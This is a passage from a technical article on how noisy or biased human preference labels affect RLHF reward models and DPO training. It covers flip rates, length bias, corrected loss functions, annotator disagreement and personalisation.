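Suppose annotators would choose the short answer with probability p if they made no mistakes, and that each recorded choice is the reverse of the intended one with probability e, the flip rate. A recorded choice of the short answer is then either an intended one that survived or a flipped choice of the detailed answer:

P(recorded choice is short) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

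With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the recorded share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 80% corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 and 68% to a gap of ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. The reward model still scores "Canberra." above the paragraph, but by about half as much. As long as e is below 0.5, the recorded share stays on the same side of 50% as p, so with enough labels the right answer still scores higher.

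Flipped labels shrink strong preferences the most. If annotators would choose the short answer 99% of the time, a 20% flip rate cuts the gap from 4.60 to 1.35. No gap can exceed 1.39 at that flip rate, because even a unanimous preference appears in only 80% of the labels. The reward model therefore distinguishes poorly between an answer that nearly everyone prefers and one that a clear majority prefers.

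Smaller reward gaps also change the language model, because its training balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best balance multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the short answer over the detailed one by exp(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. DPO is based on this result. If β is 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it will give the short one 80% of the time after training with clean labels and 68% with noisy ones. Lowering β would make up for this on average, but strong preferences would still have too little effect compared with weak ones.

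Each noisy label also carries less information. At a flip rate of e, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect a slight preference as reliably as with error-free labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

### Errors that favour the longer answer

Suppose that the short answer should win 60% of a large set of pairs, but annotators mistakenly record 30% of those wins for the longer answer and never make the opposite mistake. The short answer's recorded share is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. In log-odds, a gap of 0.41 in favour of short answers has become a gap of 0.32 in favour of longer ones. If annotators had instead flipped 30% of all labels at random, the short answer's share would have been 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 54%, which is still a majority.

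The one-way errors do more damage than the random flips, even though they make only 18% of all labels wrong, compared with 30%. One-way errors reverse the order once they affect more than p − 0.5 of all labels, which is 10% here and would be 30% at p = 0.8. Close calls are therefore the easiest to reverse, and the choice between a correct short answer and a correct detailed one is often close. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because it only increases the reward model's confidence in ranking the longer answer first.

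The 30% is invented, but the direction is plausible, since Wu and Aji's crowd annotators preferred longer answers even when these contained major errors.

The reversal depends on the reward model being unable to distinguish the pairs the short answer should win from those it should lose. Suppose the short answer should win whenever the user asks for a name and lose whenever the user asks for an explanation, and the recorded labels show it winning 70% of the first kind of pair and none of the second. A reward model that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt will rank both correctly. Real reward models presumably make such distinctions imperfectly. Length is an easy pattern to learn because it looks the same on every topic, so errors that all favor the longer answer can teach the model a general preference for length, even when they are spread over thousands of unrelated prompts. Random errors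 mostly cancel out.

### Estimating the flip rate

If each pair has one correct winner and two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e², which gives e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

InstructGPT's 73% agreement implies a flip rate of (1 − √0.46)/2, or about 16%.

Diverging preferences inflate this estimate. If nobody makes mistakes but 80% of annotators prefer "Canberra." and 20% prefer the paragraph, two annotators picked at random agree 68% of the time, and the formula returns a flip rate of 20% when the true rate is zero. The effect is smaller when tastes differ on only some pairs. If annotators split evenly by taste on 30% of pairs, they agree on half of those, so they must agree on 83% of the rest to reach 73% overall, which implies a flip rate of about 9% on the rest. Using retest rates in the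 formula avoids the problem but misses mistakes that an annotator makes both times.

Mistakes that all annotators share make the estimated flip rate too low. If every annotator wrongly prefers the longer answer in the same 18% of pairs, agreement is 100% and the estimated flip rate is zero.

The most quoted noise rate for preference data is 20–40%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives this range, based on rates collected from earlier work. It counts a preference as noisy if it conflicts with a trusted one, such as an expert's. The rates it lists for human annotators are 19–37%, all from one study. But experts make mistakes too, and if the trusted labels contained as many errors as the annotators' labels, an error rate of about 11–25% in each set would be enough to produce those conflicts.

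*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates noise without a trusted label. It uses Cleanlab, software that flags a label when a model trained on the data confidently predicts a different one, and takes the flagged share as the noise rate:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
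| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's preference data) | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These percentages measure how hard the labels are to predict, which is only loosely related to how many are wrong. Cleanlab may flag labels that reflect an annotator's sincere but unusual preference for detail, and it won't flag a mistake that most annotators make in the same way, because a model can learn to predict it.

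The 39.0% probably has another cause. Gao and colleagues count about 161,000 pairs in Anthropic's training data, half the number of items in the table. This suggests that the study labelled each answer separately, as good if it won its pair and bad if it lost. A good answer that lost to a better one would then count as bad, and a model that scores one answer at a time could hardly predict that. The first three datasets don't have this problem because they include scores for individual answers.

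The flagged share is also a poor guide to how useful the labels are. HelpSteer's flagged share is less than a tenth of HH-RLHF's, but Llama 3 70B reward models trained on either dataset scored poorly in a RewardBench category that tests picking a great answer over a good one. Wang and colleagues recall in their paper on HelpSteer2-Preference that these models got no more than 60% right, where guessing gives 50%, while a model trained on HelpSteer2 got over 80%.

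### Adding noise on purpose

Since nobody knows the true flip rate of a real dataset, researchers corrupt labels themselves and measure the effect on training. Gao and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for Anthropic's dialogues. They first trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as correct. A smaller language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the reward model, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, and trained the smaller model on the pairs with DPO. They then counted how often the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the untrained model's.

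Below a noise rate of 30%, each further ten points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels were random. This accelerating loss is to be expected, because the number of labels needed for the same reliability quadruples between 40% and 45% noise.

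Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise and found that they did similar harm when the same share of labels was reversed. In one, every label had the same chance of being reversed, while in the other two, reversals were more common when the answers had similar scores. None of the three depended on length, and except at a noise rate of 50%, the better answer in each pair was still more likely to win. The finding therefore doesn't show how much harm is done by errors that consistently favour one kind of answer, such as the longer one. The large reward model had also learned from human choices, so any bias towards longer answers in those choices counted as correct.

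One of the three kinds of noise comes from drawing each choice from the Bradley-Terry rule, with a setting that controls how random the choices are. At the setting that gives the usual rule, annotators who behaved exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes would have a noise rate between 20% and 25% on the summaries and just under 30% on the dialogues. Some of what Gao and colleagues call noise is therefore variation that an ordinary reward model already allows for.

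They also tested two common precautions against overfitting. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't reduce the damage, and randomly switching off more of the network during training made the results worse. The language model had 770 million parameters, which was small even for 2024, so the shape of the curve matters more now than the exact win rates.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a similar test on human labels. They replaced a share of the labels in HelpSteer2-Preference with random picks from the seven levels from −3 to 3 (zero is a tie), then trained Llama 3.1 8B reward models on the data. Three of the seven levels favour the wrong answer, so replacing a label that names a winner reverses it with probability 3/7. The table shows the models' scores on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, and adds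 the resulting share of reversed winners.

| Labels replaced | Winners reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Reversing the preferred answer in about a fifth of pairs lowered the score by nine points on RewardBench and by less than three on RM-Bench. Replacing 25% of labels lowered the RewardBench score by four points but not the RM-Bench score, although Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance matched training on clean labels. The four-point drop may be due to chance, because scores varied by about as much between runs with a much milder kind of noise.

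In those milder runs, which they call "systematic shift noise", they moved labels up or down by one level with equal probability. Even with every label moved, the model scored 84.6% on RewardBench, and they conclude that their method absorbs systematic biases. But moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, never into a preference for the other answer, and equal moves in both directions don't favour either side. A test of one-way errors would move every label one level towards the longer answer, so that slight preferences for "Canberra." became ties and ties became slight preferences for the paragraph.

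### Changing the loss to allow for flips

Label smoothing is the simplest remedy. Let Δ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, and σ the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry rule. The ordinary loss for one label is −ln σ(Δ), which keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model that sees one label per pair can become ever more certain of it. Smoothing mixes in a little of the opposite label:

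smoothed loss = −(1 − s) ln σ(Δ) − s ln σ(−Δ)

With s = 0.2, the loss for a single label is lowest at a gap of 1.39 and rises beyond it. This limits how much a mistaken label can affect the model, but it doesn't undo the flips. The flips already shrink the gap, and smoothing shrinks it further. When 68% of recorded choices favour the short answer, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a 61% probability of being preferred (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.68 ≈ 0.61).

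*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for the flips instead. Write ℓ(Δ) for the ordinary loss. The robust loss is

[(1 − e) ℓ(Δ) − e ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, let S be the ordinary loss when the short answer is labeled the winner and D the loss when the detailed answer is. Suppose the short answer is the correct winner and e is 0.2. Then 80% of labels contribute (0.8S − 0.2D)/0.6 and 20% contribute (0.8D − 0.2S)/0.6. The average is S, the same as with clean labels. The correction assumes that the developer knows e, that e is below 0.5, and that flips are equally likely for every pair and in both directions. In practice, the subtracted term is a weakness because it lets the loss on a single label fall without limit as the gap widens, so the model can always reduce that loss by becoming more confident.

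Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a correction without that weakness. Their loss is

−ln [(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], where a = e / (1 − e)

Apart from a constant, this is −ln[(1 − e) σ(Δ) + e σ(−Δ)], the negative logarithm of the probability of getting this label if the correct choice is flipped at random with probability e. It is also the CrowdBT formula when the developer sets one reliability for all annotators. With e = 0.2 and a recorded share of 68%, the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) is 80%, which is the share that random flips would reduce to 68%.

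The corrected loss differs most from the ordinary one when the model's scores strongly contradict a label. If the rejected answer scores 4 points higher than the chosen one, the ordinary loss pushes the gap towards the label with a strength of 0.98, where the maximum is 1. With e = 0.2, the corrected loss pushes with a strength of only 0.05, because the label is probably a mistake.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared several losses on Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries, in their original state and with another 20% or 40% of labels flipped at random. GPT-5 judged how often each trained model beat its starting point. These are the win rates for Llama 3.2 3B, in percent:

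| Loss | Dialogues, no added flips | 20% | 40% | Summaries, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Unbiased correction | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Label smoothing made almost no difference. Robust DPO and the newer correction both helped a great deal, and the newer one was only slightly better. Its lead was larger with a second model, Qwen 3 1.7B, where it averaged 79.4 against 74.5. When the researchers trained separate reward models with Llama, the new loss gained about four points on average over the ordinary loss, and the robust loss gained almost nothing.

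On the summaries, the new loss with 40% of labels flipped (77.2) beat ordinary DPO with the original labels (72.2), which is hard to explain by noise alone. The original labels may contain very many errors, or the new loss may improve training for some other reason, such as by discouraging overconfidence. Training with both losses on labels that several people had checked would help distinguish these explanations.

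The flip rate is usually unknown, so Wang, Liu and colleagues treat their estimate of it, e, as a setting to tune. They prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, a guarantee that robust DPO lacks. The proof assumes that each pair has a certain winner, which everyone would choose if nobody made mistakes. Suppose instead that 80% of annotators sincerely prefer the short answer, that there are no errors, and that the developer sets e to 0.3. At that setting, a certain winner would receive only 70% of the labels, so training treats the short answer as certain to win and keeps widening the gap between the two rewards. The rewards then fail to reflect the 20% of annotators who sincerely prefer the detailed answer.

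### What these losses do with one-way errors

The earlier example shows how each loss handles mistakes that run against short answers. The short answer deserves to win 60% of pairs, and the reward model can't tell which ones. The table gives the share of wins at which each loss is lowest when the developer sets its rate to 30%:

| Loss | Random flips at 30% | One-way flips at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 54% | 42% |
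| Label smoothing | 52% | 47% |
| Robust DPO or unbiased correction | 60% | 30% |
| Correction for one-way flips | 77% | 60% |

The two corrections that repair random flips increase the error caused by one-way flips. They treat the recorded 42% as a weakened version of a stronger preference for long answers, and so produce a preference that never existed. Smoothing still ranks the wrong answer higher, but by a smaller margin, so it does the least harm of the losses that ignore the direction of the flips.

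Wang, Liu and colleagues extend their theory to flip rates that vary from pair to pair, and show that a single setting works if it is high enough for the pair with the highest flip rate. This result applies to one-way errors only if the reward model can distinguish between the pairs and each pair has a definite winner that most labels still favour. Under those conditions, ordinary Bradley-Terry training would also rank the answers correctly, though with smaller gaps between their scores.

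The last row of the table uses a separate error rate for each direction and divides the recorded share by 0.7, since only 70% of the short answer's wins are recorded correctly. Machine-learning researchers have long used separate error rates for different labels, and a developer can do the same with "short" and "detailed" as the labels. She needs to measure the rates on a sample with carefully checked winners. Suppose the short answer should have won 120 of 200 checked pairs and the original annotators got 36 of those wrong. The estimated error rate is 30%, with a margin of about eight points either way. The corrected share then lies between 54% and 68%, so even a small sample can be enough to restore the right order. But if the flips are really random, the same correction inflates a true share of 60% to 77%, as the fourth row shows.

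*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* drops suspicious labels instead of correcting for them. Its method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the model's current scores for similar answers and removes the labels that fit worst, up to the share that Cleanlab flagged. With 20% of HelpSteer labels flipped, SelectiveRM lowered the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, compared with 0.066 for the best existing methods.

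The study also tested unequal flip rates. The error was 0.062 when 20% of good answers were labeled bad and 10% of bad ones were labeled good, and 0.060 with the rates reversed. The study reports no other method's results for this test, and the flips didn't depend on answer length. The study notes that SelectiveRM may fail when errors form regular patterns that resemble correct labels. If annotators had marked down most one-word answers to factual questions, the few fair scores would fit worst, and the method would tend to drop them.

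### Weighting labels by strength of preference

Developers can also limit the effect of labeling errors by recording how strongly annotators prefer an answer, if annotators make fewer errors when the difference is large. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled Bradley-Terry loss, −m ln σ(Δ), where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This is like showing the model a "much better" pair three times. With an older variant, −ln σ(Δ − m), the model has to separate the answers by a wider margin when the preference is stronger.

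The scaled loss produced the 2024 rise on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%, while the margin loss did no better than the ordinary one. Afsharrad and colleagues later trained three models on each of two datasets. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six cases on RewardBench but in only two on RM-Bench. Their method, which learns from the data how large a score gap separates "slightly better" from "better", came first in three of the six cases on RewardBench.

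Weighting labels by strength of preference does little to correct errors that all favour the same side. In 100 pairs from the running example, 42 labels correctly favour the short answer, 40 correctly favour the longer one, and 18 favour the longer one by mistake. Even if every correct label is "much better", with a weight of 3, and every mistake is "slightly better", with a weight of 1, short answers get only 126 of 264 units of weight, or 48%. They would get more than half only if each mistake counted for less than a ninth of a correct label.

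Weighting can change which length of answer wins even when the labels contain no errors. Because the guidelines treated matters of taste as slight preferences, a short answer will usually be only "slightly better" than a correct longer one. Suppose "better" counts twice as much as "slightly better". If short answers win 60 pairs as "slightly better" and longer ones win 40 as "better", short answers get 60 of 140 units, or 43%. A developer might accept that if she thinks a large loss for some users outweighs a small gain for more of them. But she would then be using the weights to choose whose preferences count for more, which has nothing to do with noise.

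### Taking length out of the reward

A developer can also model annotators' tendency to choose longer answers directly. She splits the reward into a content score and a length term, b times the number of doublings in length, as in the slope model for individual annotators. During training, she fits the sum of the two to the labels. When the reward model scores new answers, she drops the length term, which removes whatever part of the annotators' choices that term captured. Like separate error rates for each direction, this can correct one-way errors against short answers.

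Finding b is difficult. Suppose that the detailed answer is twice as long in every pair of the running example, where the labels show a gap of 0.32 in its favour. The labels alone can't show whether that gap reflects length or content. If the fit attributes the whole gap to length, the content scores are equal, even though the short answer should score higher. In a dataset where detail helps, the same fit would remove a legitimate advantage of longer answers, as *Reward Bias Substitution* warns.

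The developer therefore has to estimate b from pairs that differ only in length, such as a sentence about Canberra and a padded version twice as long. If annotators choose the padded version 67% of the time, b is ln(0.67/0.33), or 0.71. She fixes b at that value and fits the content scores. The short answer's gap becomes −0.32 + 0.71, or 0.39, so it wins about 60% of pairs, as it should. The numbers fit because the example assumes a tilt of the right size. Annotators may well reject obvious padding but still be swayed by a fluent paragraph. If so, b will be too small and the correction incomplete.

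The same term works in DPO. The developer adds it to the longer answer's score during training, so that the model doesn't have to make longer answers more probable just to match the annotators' bias toward them. DPO can also develop a separate length bias, because an answer's score is a sum over all its words, and a paragraph has many more words than "Canberra." Dividing the score by the number of words makes the two answers more comparable, but if the labels favour the paragraph by mistake, the model will still learn to prefer it.

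## Training when annotators disagree by taste

Suppose a developer has removed every label error, and half of her annotators prefer the answer "Canberra." while the other half prefer the detailed paragraph. Each answer wins 50% of the choices, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores. It would do the same if nobody cared about length and everyone chose at random, in which case the developer could use either answer. But when tastes are split, either answer disappoints half the users, though she could please all of them if she knew who wanted which.

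A gap of zero also means that this pair doesn't change how often the language model writes the paragraph relative to the single word. If the ratio was nine to one before training, the pair leaves it at nine to one.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error when choices come from groups with different preferences, and that the error grows as those preferences diverge. Suppose half the annotators choose the short answer "Canberra." 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. The best single prediction is 50%, which gives an average log loss of 0.69 per label. A model given each annotator's group would predict 90% or 10%, reducing the loss to 0.33. But a model with two sets of scores and no information about who is choosing would still have to predict 50%.

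*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, warns that ignoring differences in taste between annotators can bias the estimated reward. It also describes models that give each annotator a number for how closely their choices follow the shared scores. A positive number can't represent an annotator who firmly prefers the answer with the lower shared score.

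### Confidence on pairs that divide annotators

An ordinary reward model might still be useful here if it gave smaller gaps to pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models based on Llama 3 8B. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label separately. They then took about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset and recorded the probability that each model gave to the answer it ranked first:

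| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strong preferences both ways | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

An agreed preference here means no annotator chose the answer the majority rejected. The last row is a subset of the diverging pairs.

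The results for majority labels aren't surprising, because a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote produce the same label. The results for all labels are more informative, because a Bradley-Terry model that could recognise an evenly divided pair would give it a probability near 50%. Instead, training on all labels lowered confidence on every kind of pair, and on MultiPref it left confidence almost the same for agreed and diverging pairs. The models were less confident about ties, perhaps because tied answers look alike, whereas a short answer and a detailed one look different whether or not annotators agree on which is better.

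Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could use small gaps to identify pairs on which annotators had strong preferences both ways. They used the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with such a split has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair without one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the one trained on all labels scored 0.438. The HelpSteer2 models scored between 0.48 and 0.49. Size didn't help, as two public reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

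Each test set has only about 70 strongly divided pairs, so these figures have margins of error of roughly 0.08 either way, and most are consistent with chance. A developer can't use low confidence to find the pairs that divide people.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts how much annotators will vary as well as what they will prefer on average. It works as follows:

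1. For each answer, the model returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The reward that a randomly chosen annotator would give the answer is a draw from the normal distribution with those values.
2. For a pair, the difference between the two rewards is also normal. Its mean is μ(A) − μ(B) and its variance is σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B). The correlation ρ allows for annotators who give similar answers similar rewards. In training, it equals the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a setting between 0 and 1.
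3. Cut-offs turn the difference into a label. Between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, from there to 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference, and anything beyond is a strong one.
4. The area under the curve in each region gives the predicted share of annotators who choose each label. Training on all the labels brings these shares closer to the recorded ones by minimising the KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions.

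Suppose "Canberra." and the paragraph have the same mean, and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the difference has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.42. If both are 1.5, it is √(2.25 + 2.25), or 2.12. The predicted labels are then quite different:

| Label | Both σ = 0.3 | Both σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." much better | under 0.1% | 24% |
| "Canberra." slightly better | 12% | 17% |
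| Tie | 76% | 19% |
| Paragraph slightly better | 12% | 17% |
| Paragraph much better | under 0.1% | 24% |

The first column describes annotators who are all indifferent, and the second describes annotators who are divided, but Bradley-Terry would give a gap of zero for both. Suppose two annotators strongly prefer "Canberra." and two strongly prefer the paragraph. Zhang and colleagues adjust the label probabilities slightly so that none is zero. With that adjustment, the mismatch is 2.52 for the narrow curves and 0.77 for the wide ones, so training widens the curves.

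Zhang and colleagues flag divided pairs by calculating |μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(σ(A) + σ(B)) and looking for low values. They choose λ on separate data. When λ is 1, the two cases score −0.6 and −3.

A normal curve has a single peak, so it describes two opposed groups of annotators badly. Even the wide curves predict 19% ties, though nobody in either group would choose a tie. People who like detail presumably also dislike one-word answers, which would make the two rewards negatively correlated, but a share of ties can't be negative, so the model has to exaggerate the standard deviations to compensate. A large σ also doesn't show why annotators differ, because the labels would look just as divided if half the annotators missed a factual error.

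### How well detection works

On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model detected strongly divided pairs with an AUROC of 0.615. Its choice of answer matched annotators' labels 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. No model could score close to 100%, because Zhang and colleagues counted every annotator's label, including those that contradict each other. On HelpSteer2, the mean-and-variance model's detection AUROC was 0.582, and its accuracy was again almost the same as the Bradley-Terry model's.

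A different design predicts the probability of each of the five helpfulness scores, so its predictions can have two peaks. On HelpSteer2 it did better at detection, scoring 0.648, but its accuracy was lower than Bradley-Terry's (65.9% compared with 68.3%).

These results are modest. MultiPref's test set had 74 strongly divided pairs among 500. At an AUROC of 0.615, if the detection scores follow bell curves of equal width, flagging the 50 pairs scored most likely to be strongly divided would catch about 13 of the 74, compared with about seven for a random 50. That could help a developer decide where to spend money on extra annotators, but it is far too inaccurate for deciding which pairs to drop. On HelpSteer2, the AUROC of 0.582 is barely distinguishable from chance.

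The five-score model may also be poorly suited to detecting disagreement over length. It flags an answer when the lowest and highest scores both have a substantial probability, as when some annotators find an answer worthless and others find it perfect. "Canberra." scored 4, 4 and 2, so a model that predicted those scores exactly wouldn't flag it. Zhang and colleagues used the five-score model to rank prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. Of the 50 prompts ranked most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were unclear tasks. The researchers looked only for those two causes, so some of the rest may concern length.

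### Model judges and divided pairs

Developers who use a language model to evaluate answers have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave a model judge the prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark linked to Chatbot Arena, and counted how often it chose a winner rather than a tie. On MultiPref, it chose a winner for 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed on a preference and 73.8% of diverging pairs. The rate fell to 42.6% when most annotators had declared a tie, so the judge was responding to similarity between answers. On HelpSteer2, the rate was 57.3% for diverging pairs and 64.6% for agreed ones, but it was 65.0% for pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

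If three of four annotators prefer the short answer, a judge that names a winner may match the majority. But a narrow win counts as much as a unanimous one, so a model with a consistent policy can lose many comparisons that would split human users. On prompts that left the task unclear, for instance, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test for length, but a model that always answers factual questions in one word could also lose many such comparisons, especially under a judge that favours longer answers.

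Some researchers recommend that general evaluations use only examples on which people agree. This would remove the pairs that matter to a developer studying length. She could instead keep them and compare how often the judge chooses the short answer with how often people do.

### One length for everyone

The simplest policy is to give every user the same kind of answer. If 60% of users prefer the short answer "Canberra." and the rest prefer a detailed one, always giving the short answer satisfies 60% of them. A model that reproduces the population's split, giving the short answer 60% of the time regardless of who is asking, satisfies only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Learning the right proportions is useful only if the model can also match answers to users.

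A single policy can compromise, for example by answering "Canberra." and adding one sentence of context. People who want only the name can stop reading there, though some will still object to the extra sentence, and those who wanted the full paragraph get less than they wanted. The developer should test the compromise against both original answers, because it may not be anyone's first choice.

If the developer writes the policy into the annotators' instructions, she should still ask them which answer they would prefer to receive themselves. Otherwise, she won't know how many people the policy displeases.

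### Length from the prompt or from the user

A model can also infer the preferred length from the request, without knowing the user's general tastes. For example, a user who writes "One word: capital of Australia?" wants a short answer. Ordinary training on pooled labels can teach a model some of this, because people who want short answers may phrase their questions differently from people who want explanations.

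Models don't yet seem to give brief answers reliably when a prompt calls for them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of such prompts and reports that models included avoidable text even when answering factual questions with a fixed answer. Newer and more capable models weren't consistently more concise, which suggests that the later stages of training affect conciseness more than general ability does. But the benchmark assumes that brevity is right for these prompts. An annotator who wanted a paragraph about Canberra would disagree, and the question "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't show whether the user wants a short or a detailed answer.

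Knowing a user's personal traits may not settle which answer length to give them either. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants remember the way users like to interact, cites earlier research in which personality did not predict preferred length. It also cites a study of a music recommender that let users open a chart explaining each song. The chart made people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking more confident in their playlists, and made people who do enjoy it less confident. A button that reveals more detail about Canberra might therefore not please everyone, though this is only a hint, since a playlist is quite different from a factual answer.

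The remaining option is to let users choose "brief" or "detailed" in a menu, which supplies the information that the pooled labels lack. The nearest evidence that people would welcome this comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 530 people about ways of personalising a language model. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the acceptability of methods based on preferences they state or ratings they give at 74.2 on average, and that of methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics at 52.5. The survey didn't ask about a length setting.

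A length setting needs a default, so the developer still has to choose a policy for people who never change it. A single setting can also fail to suit all of one person's questions, since someone may want one word for a capital city and a page on mortgage rates. A preference for "brief" would have to mean brief for the kind of question asked.

### Learning the tastes of groups

Shen and colleagues try to recover different preferences from ordinary chosen-and-rejected labels, without knowing who gave them. Their model has several sets of scores and a router, a small network that reads the prompt and decides how much weight each set gets. With two sets, the prediction is

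P(A preferred to B) = w₁ · logistic(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + w₂ · logistic(r₂(A) − r₂(B))

where w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Suppose the first set gives "Canberra." a 90% chance of winning and the second gives it 10%. If the prompt mentions a crossword and the router sets the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the combined probability is 74%. If the prompt mentions a school project and the weights are reversed, it is 26%.

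In a second stage, the developer takes some of the prompts and adds a statement of what the user wants. The router then shifts weight towards the sets that best predict those users' choices. Shen and colleagues used 50 such examples for each quality they tested.

On HelpSteer2, this raised average accuracy to 78.3%, from 76.3% with a single set of scores. Accuracy on helpfulness rose from 78.4% to 83.2%, but on verbosity it fell from 88.2% to 85.1%. The gain was much larger on a second dataset with more varied criteria, from 65.9% to 82.2%.

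The verbosity figures measure how often a model ranked the wordier answer first, because Shen and colleagues built the test by treating whichever answer scored higher on a quality as the preferred one. The single model did so in 88.2% of the verbosity pairs. It would have been wrong just as often for a user who wanted brevity, but the test included no such user. The test's groups are also rating scales rather than groups of people, a limit that Shen and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call their settings partially synthetic.

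*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) separated real annotators into groups and trained a reward model for each. The separate models fitted their groups better. The paper describes the work as preliminary, and it tested only whether the models predicted known preferences. It did not use them to produce new answers.

### Learning the tastes of individuals

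Training a separate reward model for each person would take too many labels. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead uses a few reward functions that everyone shares and gives each annotator her own weights for combining them. Suppose one function scores "Canberra." two points above the paragraph and the other scores it two points below. For an annotator with weights of 0.8 on the first function and 0.2 on the second, "Canberra." scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, or 1.2, points higher, so she should choose it 77% of the time. With the weights reversed, she should choose it 23% of the time. Since the two weights add up to 1, the developer needs to estimate only one number for each new person.

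Some corrections for individual annotators can't account for their preferences about length. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusts a shared reward model's scores for each annotator with a multiplier and an offset, which account for how severely she scores and how much of the scale she uses. For 1,394 people in PRISM, the adjustment reduced the typical error in predicting their 0–100 scores from 25.5 points to 23.3. But a positive multiplier and an offset never change which answer scores higher, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. The method would make Ana's and Ben's scores comparable but wouldn't help with Cleo's.

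Raj's way of handling small samples is more widely useful. It pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, and keeps a share of the personal estimate equal to

variance between people / (variance between people + sampling variance of the estimate)

A developer could apply this to length slopes. In a group with equal numbers of people like Cleo (+0.8) and Dan (−0.4), slopes average 0.2 with a variance of 0.36. If 20 pairs give an estimate of 0.8 for Cleo, with a sampling variance of about 0.21, the share is 0.63. The developer should then use a slope of 0.58, which is 63% of the way from the group average to Cleo's estimate. If 100 pairs gave the same estimate, the slope should be 0.74. If length behaves like severity, Cleo's background would be a poor substitute for these labels. Of six traits that Raj tested, only gender had a detectable link with the corrections, and it explained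 1.8% of the variation in the offset.

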